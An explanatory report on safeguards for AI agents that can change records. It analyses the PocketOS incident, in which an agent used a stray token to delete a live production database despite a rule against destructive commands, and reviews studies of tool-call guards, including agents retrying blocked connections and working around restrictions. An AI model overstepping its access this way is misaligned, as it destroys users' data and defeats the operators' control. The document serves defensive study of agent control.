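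Press reports differ on the agent's task. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) describes "infrastructure optimisation" and a misread command to clean up unused resources. Crane's post mentions no such command, and Abdelwahab writes that nobody told the agent to delete a database. Their version is more reliable because Crane watched the deletion from his computer.

Reports also differ on the recovery. When Crane posted, more than 30 hours after the deletion, he was still waiting to hear whether Railway could recover anything newer than the old backup. Techzine reports that PocketOS couldn't fully recover its recent data. Abdelwahab later wrote that Railway had restored the database and that the customer had all its data back. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane confirmed the recovery. Techzine's version probably reflects what Crane knew when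 he wrote his first post.

The recovery came too late to prevent all the harm. On the Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

### Which safeguard would have stopped each step

| What happened | What would have stopped it |
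|---|---|
| The agent found a token in an unrelated file | Provisioning: the agent works on a machine with no stored credentials except those for its task |
| A token for web domains could delete a live volume | Fencing: the token permits only changes to domains, or a gateway refuses deletions |
| Railway deleted the volume immediately | Staging: the deletion stays pending for 48 hours, or until a person approves it through a separate channel |
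| The backups disappeared with the volume | Backup rule: one copy is in a separate account that no credential within the agent's reach can alter |
| Crane waited more than 30 hours to learn whether he could get the data back | Recovery drill: staff have already practised the restore and know whom to call |

Any one of the first three safeguards would probably have been enough. Crane noticed the deletion within minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have given him plenty of time to cancel it. PocketOS had a written rule against destructive commands, but it was only an instruction to the model.

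Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but that Railway's token page didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's *Public API* partly supports him, since it lists a token that works in only one environment. But it lists no way to restrict which operations a token created in Railway's dashboard can perform. If Crane needed to manage domains in the live environment, a token limited to that environment could presumably still have deleted the live volume.

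Crane also wants a confirmation step that an agent can't complete, and suggests typing the volume's name as one option. But an agent can type the name too, and the name wouldn't have distinguished the live volume from the test one. His other suggestion, approval through a separate channel such as a text message, is stronger as long as the agent can't read the messages.

### What Railway changed and which routes stayed open

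Railway already had a form of write staging. Its dashboard kept deleted volumes for 48 hours and held other changes for review until the customer deployed them. The agent's request went straight to the API, where deletions had no such delay. Eleven days earlier, another customer had lost a live database in the same way. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban describes choosing the wrong volume out of two, and a Railway employee replied that the API bypassed the dashboard's safeguard.

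After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, according to its *Changelog #0288* (2026). It also delayed deletion of the backups. Abdelwahab writes that Railway will reconsider how it presents the choice of token.

These changes closed one write path, but customers soon lost data through others. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asked Railway to recover tables that a database command had deleted. According to a reply, the safeguards for deleted volumes didn't apply because the volume was intact. In May 2026, muckenhammer-create learned in *Production Data Loss* that the 48-hour delay covers deleted volumes but not wiped ones.

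An agent using Railway's MCP server could still make a wrong change with the server's fixed set of tools, and the server cannot control what the agent does if it also has a command line and a stored token. Abdelwahab, who recommends that agents use the server, therefore overstates its protection by writing that the fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

### Searching the office for other routes

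In the benefits office, the search should cover everything the agent's account can read, run or edit, including things it has no reason to use. Suppose the office recently gave the agent a tool that runs short scripts, so it can tidy spreadsheets.

1. **Credentials.** Someone logs in as the agent and searches every file, setting and script for passwords and tokens. For each one, they find out what it permits by trying it on a copy of the system, because its name or original purpose may be misleading. Some credentials are broad by design. Datta (2026), in *Railway's security incident*, explains that anyone holding a connection string for the database service Prisma Postgres can read and write the whole database, and that nobody can limit the string to certain tables. Creating a new string doesn't disable the old one, so the office also has to check that old credentials no longer work.

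2. **General tools.** A command line, a script runner, a raw SQL tool or a tool that sends web requests can turn a stray credential into a write. The designer pairs each such tool with each credential from the first step and asks what the two could change together. The script tool looks harmless until someone finds a report script with the database password in it.

3. **Automatic jobs.** An agent that can only edit files may still be able to change a database if another program acts on those files. On Railway, a customer can have every change to a project's code go live automatically. In the office, a nightly job might import account numbers from a spreadsheet in a shared folder. An agent that edits the spreadsheet then changes where money goes, without ever calling `update_bank_details`. Finding these jobs usually means asking the people who maintain the database, because the agent's tool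 list won't mention them.

4. **Mislabelled tools.** Because labels can be wrong, the designer runs every supposedly read-only tool on a copy of the system and compares the data before and after.

The office can also work backwards from the record. Each week, software lists every committed change to a bank account or award and tries to match it to an approval record or a clerk's own login. A change that matches neither came by a route the search missed. This check can find routes nobody thought to look for, but only after a write has gone through, and it fails if the agent uses a clerk's password.

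The office should replace the password in the report script with one that grants read-only access, disable the old password, and move the script out of the agent's reach. It should also route the nightly import's changes through the fence and the staging layer, so that rows without a supporting letter go to a clerk.

### Tests before launch and afterwards

The office should run these tests on a copy of its systems before the agent goes live.

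1. Use every credential from the search to try to change an award. Only the commit program's login should succeed.
2. Give the agent an expired password for one of its tools and record what it tries next. Leave a fake token in an unrelated file, set up to raise an alarm if anyone uses it.
3. Delete a test record through each available route, including the office's own screens, the API and a database command, and try to restore it each time.
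4. Put a wrong value in each file that an automatic job reads, and check whether it reaches the record.
5. Stop the agent in the middle of a task and measure how long its writes continue. Drafts that people have already approved may still commit unless the stop covers the commit program too.

The second test recreates the start of the PocketOS incident. It needs many runs because a model doesn't behave the same way every time. If the agent would use the fake token in 5% of runs, 20 runs would miss the problem 36% of the time. About 60 runs would give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

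The office should repeat the tests whenever it adds a tool, a credential or an automatic job, or changes the model. It should also repeat them at a fixed interval, perhaps every three months, because staff will leave new passwords in files without telling anyone.

A recovery drill tests whether the office can get its data back. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* recommends restoring a backup into a separate scratch database, comparing each table's row count with that of the live table, and checking some recent entries. Staff then record how long the restore took and how old the backup was.

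Suppose the office's restore takes three hours and its backup dates from midnight. If an agent destroyed the database at 15:00, the office would have its data back at 18:00 but would have to redo everything since it opened at 9:00. That is about 150 agent changes, at 25 an hour, plus the clerks' own work. If the payment run starts at 17:00, before the restore finishes, the office also needs a way to postpone it.

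The drill should start when someone discovers the loss, not when the restore begins. Railway's chief executive told Leib that his team restored PocketOS's backups 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. Most of the delay came before they connected, even though Crane had publicly alerted him within ten minutes of the deletion. An office that depends on a hosting company should find out whom it can reach there on a Saturday.

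Where the backup is kept also matters. According to Railway's guide, only copies that the customer has exported elsewhere survive the deletion of a project or volume. Railway keeps its own emergency copies, but customers can't test or control them. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes a similar problem that didn't involve an AI agent. Google Cloud deleted the systems of a $124 billion fund, and copies in other Google regions didn't prevent the loss. The fund still had its data because it kept a backup with another company.

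For smaller errors, a database that archives every change is more useful. Railway's version can rebuild the database as it was at any moment in roughly the past four weeks, alongside the live one. Staff can then restore only the damaged rows and keep everyone's later work. The archive starts when the customer switches it on, so the office has to do this before the agent's first write.

### Expected harm in an ordinary week

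For the writes that do go through the mediated path, the office can estimate the average harm by multiplying five quantities for each kind of write and adding up the results:

*H* = Σ (*N* × *e* × *m* × *u* × *L*)

- *H* is the expected harm in a week.
- Σ means the sum over all kinds of write.
- *N* is the number of writes of that kind in a week.
- *e* is the share of them that are wrong after the fence has rejected what it can.
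- *m* is the share of wrong writes that review misses, or 100% if nobody reviews them.
- *u* is the share of those missed errors that the office doesn't undo before they cause a loss.
- *L* is the average loss from one such error.

Assume, as before, a 3% error rate and an 80% catch rate for bank details and awards, and that a daily check finds half of the errors reviewers miss. An error that nobody catches in time costs $1,200, or about two months' payments. Wrong addresses and notes cost far less, and someone corrects most of them before they do any harm.

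| Kind of write | *N* | *e* | *m* | *u* | *L* | Expected harm a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank details and awards | 200 | 3% | 20% | 50% | $1,200 | $720 |
| Addresses and notes | 800 | 3% | 100% | 25% | $20 | $120 |

The total is $840 a week, or about $44,000 a year. If reviewers caught only 40% of errors, the total would rise to $2,280 a week. The estimate is most useful for comparing safeguards. Without the daily check, *u* for bank details and awards would be 100%, so the check prevents $720 of harm a week. Reviewing all 800 addresses and notes in advance would take about 53 hours and prevent at most $120 of harm.

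The office must measure *u* only on errors that got past the reviewers, since those are probably harder for the daily check to catch too. The formula also counts no harm from an error that staff undo in time, although undoing it takes work.

### The worst case

An average doesn't tell the office what one very bad day could cost. For that, it can assume that every write goes wrong, that reviewers approve all of them and that nobody recovers any money:

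*W* = *R* × *T* × *L*

Here *W* is the worst-case loss, *R* is the number of writes the system permits per hour, *T* is the number of hours until someone discovers the fault and stops the agent, and *L* is the loss per write. Suppose the office initially has no daily cap and permits 20 changes an hour to bank details and awards combined. If nobody notices a fault for an eight-hour day, the worst-case loss is 20 × 8 × $1,200 = $192,000. Limiting changes to five an hour and checking every four hours reduces it to 5 × 4 × $1,200 = $24,000.

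A limit of five an hour only just covers the work, because the office has 200 such changes in a 40-hour week. If the agent were out of service for a day, 40 changes would pile up, and it could never catch up within normal hours. A limit of six an hour would let it clear that backlog in the following week, but would raise the worst case to $28,800. The spare capacity seems to justify that increase.

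A daily cap is less effective than an hourly one. With a cap of 40 changes a day and no hourly limit, a faulty agent could make all 40 before the first check, causing a loss of $48,000.

The four hours also depend on the fault being easy to see. Suppose a clerk compares five recent changes with the original letters at each check. If every change is wrong, she will find out at the first check, but if one in ten is wrong, she has only about a 41% chance of finding an error at each check. She also needs a way to stop the agent at once, which a legal commentary on the PocketOS case, published by Mondaq, lists among its minimum safeguards.

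The $24,000 worst case applies only to write paths that the hourly limit covers. At PocketOS, the agent needed only one write to cause the harm. If the invented office has 10,000 claimants receiving an average of $635 a month, a single database command on an uncovered path could redirect $6.35 million in the next payment run. An office that hasn't searched for uncovered paths has no basis for telling its managers that $24,000 is the most it can lose.

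### Harm that neither estimate counts

Both formulas count writes, so they give zero for a leak. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) report in *Incident Report* that an attacker broke into Railway's systems in October 2026 and decrypted stored customer settings in up to 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. That was not an agent's mistake, but an agent can also disclose data without changing any record. DAPLab cites a flaw in ChatGPT that let attackers extract Gmail data without the user clicking on anything. The benefits office needs to estimate separately how many files its agent can read and how a leak would harm the people in them. A leak can also create new write paths, because settings like those at Railway often contain database passwords.

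Errors may also arrive together. At a rate of 3%, the office would expect 312 errors a year in bank details and awards. There could be six every week, or there could be 200 in one week after an update makes the scanner misread every seven as a one, and about two a week otherwise. The bad week would be much harder to handle. Reviewers who compare drafts with the scanned text would miss nearly all of those errors, so *m* would rise with *e*. The office should estimate the harm from such a week separately, using a high value for both.

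Small errors can go unnoticed for years. Suppose the agent overlooks a $3 monthly heating supplement in 2,000 cases. Claimants would lose $72,000 a year, but few would complain about $3. The office's measured error rate would stay the same because it includes only errors that someone has found. Recalculating the award from the values in the database wouldn't reveal the error if the agent never entered the supplement. A clerk would have to take a random sample of cases and work out each award from the original letters, without looking at the agent's entries first.

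## What the safeguards cost in completed work, time and money

The safeguards would create four problems for the invented benefits office. Some tasks become impossible, such as a bank change for a couple who share an account, because the fence always blocks it. Other tasks are still possible, but the agent fails to finish them. For example, it might give up when it could have satisfied a rule by opening the claimant's letter. The agent also uses more computation when it retries a blocked call or looks for another route. Finally, drafts have to wait for caseworkers.

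Published success rates usually don't separate tasks that the safeguards made impossible from tasks that the agent could have finished but didn't. Completing the first kind requires loosening a rule or giving the task to a clerk, while a clearer refusal message may be enough for the agent to complete the second.

### What restrictions cost coding agents

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurement. It tested twelve pairings of a model with agent software on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents work through a computer's command line. The paper also introduces Boundary-Bench, which runs the same tasks at three levels of restriction.

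At the open level, the agent has administrator rights, can reach any website and can change any file. At the middle level, it loses only the administrator rights. The strictest level is based on security controls from NIST, the US standards agency. It also limits the agent to 205 approved web domains and makes most of the file system read-only. Nobody tells the agent about these limits, so it discovers them through ordinary error messages.

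Each of the twelve pairings attempted each task three times at each level. Under the strictest level, every pairing's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its cost rose, by 16.0% to 167.3%.

| Model and agent software | Success, open level | Success, strictest level | Change in points | Change in cost | Change in points on the 82 solvable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, Grok Build | 82.0% | 74.9% | −7.1 | +167.3% | −2.4 |
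| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 83.9% | 74.2% | −9.7 | +29.2% | −3.2 |
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 79.0% | 67.8% | −11.2 | +18.6% | −4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 74.9% | 63.3% | −11.6 | +33.0% | −4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 77.5% | 65.2% | −12.3 | +34.8% | −6.1 |
| MiniMax M3, Terminus-2 | 59.6% | 44.2% | −15.4 | +35.8% | −10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Codex | 79.0% | 63.3% | −15.7 | +23.0% | −9.7 |
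| Qwen3.7 Max, Terminus-2 | 56.9% | 40.4% | −16.5 | +34.4% | −11.8 |
| Kimi K3, Terminus-2 | 72.3% | 54.7% | −17.6 | +46.9% | −12.2 |
| GLM-5.2, Terminus-2 | 73.4% | 55.8% | −17.6 | +30.8% | −13.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | 71.9% | 53.9% | −18.0 | +16.0% | −12.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 73.4% | 55.1% | −18.3 | +21.4% | −13.5 |

With three attempts per task, small differences between the rows mean little. The last column leaves out seven tasks that had no permitted solution at the strictest level. Six required the agent to write to a location that had become read-only, and one required a file from a blocked website. Without them, the losses shrink to between 2.4 and 13.5 points.

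Tasks that an agent has no permitted way to finish can also be expensive. Subtracting the cost of the 82 solvable tasks from the total shows that the Grok pairing spent about $1 on the other seven at the open level and about $48 at the strictest. The increase accounts for 60% of its extra spending.

The change in total cost can also understate the increase in cost per completed task when fewer tasks succeed. Claude Sonnet 5's total cost rose by 21.4%, but its cost per completed task rose by about 62%.

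### How the agents failed

On the 82 solvable tasks, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Most of the drop came from losing administrator rights, since success had already fallen to 66.9% at the middle level. The agents rarely gave up, with early stops rising only from 2.4% to 2.7% of runs. Runs that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and runs with a wrong solution rose from 12.8% to 15.5%.

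Agents typically abandoned the blocked route and built a workaround. For instance, if they couldn't install a program in the usual way, they compiled it from its source code. Davidovich and colleagues ran one compiling task 100 times at the open level and 100 times at the strictest. The success rate was 84% at both levels, but the median cost nearly tripled at the strictest. Some agents also kept retrying blocked connections. Runs that hit the network block averaged 10.5 refused connections, though some of those were automatic retries by installation software.

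A few failures were close to successes. In one statistics task, the agents computed the right estimates in 34 of 36 runs, but every run failed the final checks because the agents had installed the software where other programs couldn't find it. In another task, the scoring program looked for a tool only in a folder that agents could no longer write to. After the researchers corrected the scoring program, success at the strictest level rose from 0% to 80.6%. The main results use the original scoring, so they slightly overstate the losses.

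The losses were also fairly predictable from whether the benchmark's own reference solution still worked at the strictest level. It did for 50 of the tasks, and success on those barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. For the other 32 solvable tasks, the researchers had to write a new reference solution, and success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%.

### Why record-keeping may be different

These percentages probably don't apply to the benefits office. A coding agent that can't install a program has many other ways to get one, and it spends money trying them. If the office's fence blocks a call to `update_bank_details`, the agent should have no other way to change the account. It may therefore fail sooner and more cheaply, leaving more work for clerks.

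An office also has more control over which tasks become impossible. Terminal-Bench's tasks often assume administrator rights, and the researchers deliberately didn't adjust their list of approved websites to suit the tasks. An office writes its fence for work it already knows, so it can check each rule against ordinary cases before launch. It can also explain a refusal, whereas the coding agents got only errors such as "permission denied".

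Boundary-Bench is still relevant to the office's budgets, because an agent with a general tool, such as a script runner, may keep looking for workarounds much as the coding agents did. Stopping the agent after a set number of refusals would save money and send the case to a clerk sooner.

### Refusing individual calls with LEANGUARD

Tests of tool-call policies are closer to the office's work. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) describe software that checks each call against rules written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can verify. They tested it on 278 simulated customer-service tasks for a retailer, an airline and a telecoms company, using five Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters.

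The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the guard. With the guard, they completed 68.9% when refusal messages contained only a notice that the call hadn't run, and 70.9% when the messages included the broken rule and a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange.

The loss with bare refusals is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). The smaller loss with explanations could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21), though the test doesn't rule out a real loss. The difference between the two kinds of refusal wasn't significant either (p = 0.13). There is better evidence that explanations help the agent recover, since they raised the share of refused actions that it later carried out properly from 5.5% to 9.1% (p = 0.02).

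With explained refusals, the 2-billion-parameter model gained 4.4 points and the 27-billion-parameter model lost 6.5. Much of the variation between models may be noise, because each model attempted each task once per condition and the simulated customers didn't always behave the same way. The largest model failed 43 tasks with explained refusals that it completed with bare ones, but in 35 of them the guard hadn't refused anything, so the model never received an explanation.

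The kind of task seems to matter more. With explained refusals, success fell 7.9 points on retail tasks but rose about 2.5 points on both airline and telecoms tasks. One retail rule was stricter than the benchmark's policy and blocked 158 calls across the two guarded conditions, which may explain part of the drop in retail. Another 72 calls failed because of faults in the guard's supporting software, mainly in how it handled prices.

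With explained refusals, the agents completed about 25 fewer of 1,390 tasks, but without the guard they made forbidden changes in at least 28. For an office that changes awards, preventing those changes would be worth the lost completions.

### Policies that a model writes for each task

LEANGUARD's rules stay the same for every customer. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which a model writes a new policy for each request and ordinary software enforces it, as in ToolFence. A policy can require steps in a set order and check a later call against earlier results. For example, it can allow a refund only to someone who appears in last week's transactions.

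On 20 long tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark with 32 applications, four models completed 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 of 80 without a policy. This difference could easily be due to chance. On the shorter AgentDojo tasks, each model completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks with Sapien.

Sapien blocks some valid work because the model writes the policy before it sees any data. One policy required a booking at "London Luxury Hotel", the user's name for it, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". Another blocked an update to a "standing order" because the system stored it as a one-time payment. Some policies also left out a lookup tool that the agent needed.

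A policy written in advance from a company's rulebook can have similar faults. *NOMOS* describes how a model turned the rule "authenticate the user before any action" into a ban on every tool until the user had been authenticated. The ban included the two lookup tools needed for authentication, so every tool stayed blocked in every conversation.

Coarser rules can block more valid work than finer ones. Tiffany and colleagues also tested an allow-list, which permits or forbids each tool for a whole task. It completed fewer Toolathlon tasks than Sapien with three of the four models and the same number with the fourth. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to carry out a to-do list that had arrived by email. The allow-list forbade sending email because the user hadn't mentioned it, but completing the to-do list required a reply. Sapien waited until the agent had read the to-do list,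 then allowed a reply to the sender only.

The allow-list also gave less protection, blocking 32.4% of the full set of Toolathlon attacks, compared with 64.6% for Sapien. When a rule can't limit how the agent uses a tool, it can only allow too much or too little.

Sapien's clearest drawback is that tasks take longer. The average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without a policy. On AgentDojo's short tasks, the averages were 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien and 12 to 62 without a policy. Writing the policy took 148 seconds of the Toolathlon average, so the rest of the task was slightly faster than it was without one. On tasks that the agent completed both ways, it made about 20% fewer model calls with Sapien, apparently because the policy gave it a plan. Cordon also reduced computation in some tests, but by ending unsafe runs early.

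### Why the figures disagree

Claims about how safeguards affect completed work, time and money often draw on two systems from 2025. One of them, CaMeL, keeps untrusted text from influencing which steps an agent takes. According to *NOMOS*, agents completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it in CaMeL's best-known test, and the loss ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points across six model set-ups. Davidovich and colleagues report that CaMeL used 2.8 times as many tokens. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the models are old.

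Progent checks each call against rules about tools and their arguments. Its developers reported a loss of about three points when a model wrote the rules. Two other teams later ran it and found losses of 5.8 and 16.7 points. The larger loss was measured on only 16 banking tasks and has a 95% interval of 4.2 to 31.2 points.

A safeguard can also raise the completion rate. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) explains that when a test scores the final state of a database, an agent that makes a forbidden change it can't reverse has already failed the task. If the change is blocked, the agent can still complete the task. *NOMOS* reports that GPT-4o mini's success rate on airline tasks rose from 29.6% to 42.0% with four hand-written checks.

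| Safeguard | Measured by | Tasks | Completed without it | Completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four hand-written checks | *Reason Less, Verify More* | Airline customer service | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| LEANGUARD, explained refusals | Sankar and colleagues | Customer service | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| Sapien | Tiffany and colleagues | Long tasks across many applications | 56% | 54% |
| Progent | Its developers | AgentDojo | 79.4% | 76.3% |
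| Progent | Sankar and colleagues | Customer service | 72.7% | 66.9% |
| Progent | *NOMOS* | AgentDojo banking | 79.2% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | *NOMOS* | AgentDojo banking | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Strictest operating-system limits | Davidovich and colleagues | Coding, solvable tasks only | 72.5% | 65.1% |

The type of task explains much of the disagreement. NOMOS allows a payment only if the user named the account or the account appears in past transactions. This blocks payments to an attacker's account, but also blocks legitimate payments when the account number appears only in the bill. In the benefits office, every new account number arrives in a letter, so the same rule would refuse every bank change. The office's fence avoids this by checking the number against the letter.

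The amount of work lost also depends on how finely the fence is drawn, as the allow-list shows, and probably on the refusal message. Completion rates also vary with the model and its software. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 71.9% of the unrestricted coding tasks with Codex but 34.5% with Grok Build, a larger gap than any restriction caused. A published figure for another organisation's model, tools and rules is therefore a poor guide to what an office will lose.

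### Waiting for a person

None of these figures includes the time a draft spends waiting for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that, of the safeguard categories it examined, only approval during a task pauses the agent for a human decision. No published study seems to have measured how long agents wait when the approver is busy or away.

*When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports the closest measurement, from an experiment with 48 people. Confirming an agent's work at intermediate points reduced task completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it, probably because they could catch a mistake before the agent built on it. But the participants were already at their screens, and approval may add hours when a claimant's draft has to wait in a queue.

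Many organisations can tolerate some delay, though waiting overnight is different from waiting a few minutes. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports a survey in which 66% of agents in use had response-time limits of minutes or longer, and another 17% had no set limit. Only five of the 20 cases that the researchers examined in interviews needed an immediate response.

The benefits office can estimate its own delay from its timetable. Suppose the agent produces 40 bank and award drafts evenly between 9:00 and 17:00, and a caseworker starts reviewing at 14:00 each day. Drafts produced before 14:00 wait two and a half hours on average, but later ones wait until the next afternoon. Across all 40 drafts, the average wait for a review session to start is ten hours, and 15 drafts a day miss that night's payment run.

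If she splits the same reviewing time between sessions at 11:00 and 15:00, the average wait falls to six hours, and ten drafts miss the run. The office could cut much of the delay by changing its timetable, without removing a safeguard.

### Whether safeguards make write access possible

Many organisations would never let an agent without safeguards, the baseline used so far, change their records. Their realistic alternative is a read-only agent. Even if a fence lowers an agent's success rate by a few points, the fenced agent may still do much more useful work than a read-only one.

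In a separate test covering seven kinds of work, including travel, finance and medicine, Sankar and colleagues gave agents permission to read but not to write. Success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. About half of the lost tasks were medical ones in which the guard blocked patient registration, and most of the others needed a write that nobody had authorised. In telecoms, where ordinary tasks rarely need a write, success stayed at about 75%.

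Suppose a clerk in the invented office takes three minutes to enter a change that a read-only agent has prepared. Entering all 1,000 weekly changes would take 50 hours. If the agent has write access with safeguards, staff spend about 13 hours reviewing the 200 consequential drafts. If the fence also wrongly blocks 30 changes a week and each takes a clerk ten minutes, that adds five hours. The total is about 18 hours, so write access with safeguards saves about 32 hours a week compared with read-only access.

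The argument is reasonable, but it depends on what the organisation would otherwise do. If a company would give its agent full write access anyway, every task the fence blocks is a loss to weigh against the harm the fence prevents. None of these studies tested whether safeguards persuade organisations to grant write access. Managers may also grant access too readily if they believe a fence covers routes that nobody has looked for.

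### Measuring the cost in one's own office

The cheapest test is for the office to take 500 past changes that clerks have confirmed were right and run each through the fence on a copy of the system. If the fence rejects 15, it is blocking about 3% of valid changes, give or take 1.5 percentage points. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) defines the loss from a safeguard similarly, as the chance that it alters an action that complies with the policy.

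Such a replay can expose a bad rule before launch. *NOMOS* ran its rules over recorded conversations and found one that refused 95.9% of the relevant calls in successful runs. The replay should include the commit guards, which can also stop safe writes. A replay can't show what the agent would do after a refusal, so the office also needs a trial with the agent.

In the trial, the agent does the same tasks on a copy of the system with and without the safeguards. Small drops in the completion rate are hard to detect this way. If the agent completes 73% of tasks without safeguards, the office would need about 1,300 independent runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point drop, and about 7,900 for a two-point drop. Reading every refusal is more practical. A clerk can mark each one as correct or wrong and, if it was wrong, note whether the agent could have found another,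 permitted way to do the task.

The office should divide its total computing bill by the number of completed tasks, so that the cost of failed runs is included. It should also record when each draft was ready, when a caseworker opened it, when she decided and when it was committed, so that time in the queue can be separated from time in review. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends tracking how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. A short review time is good only if reviewers still catch errors.

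For the invented office, with staff time at $30 an hour, a week's results might look like this.

| Cost | Amount in a week | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Valid changes with no permitted route | 12, at ten minutes each for a clerk | $60 |
| Valid changes that failed although a permitted route existed | 18, at ten minutes each for a clerk | $90 |
| Extra computation | 3 cents on each of 1,000 changes | $30 |
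| Review of bank and award drafts | 13 hours and 20 minutes | $400 |
| Waiting | 50 drafts miss that night's payment run | Depends on whose payment was due |

Better refusal messages might recover some of the $90, but review is by far the largest expense. Under the earlier harm assumptions, review prevents $2,880 of harm a week if reviewers catch 80% of errors and $1,440 if they catch 40%. Reviewers who caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, would prevent about $490, only slightly more than the $400 that review costs.
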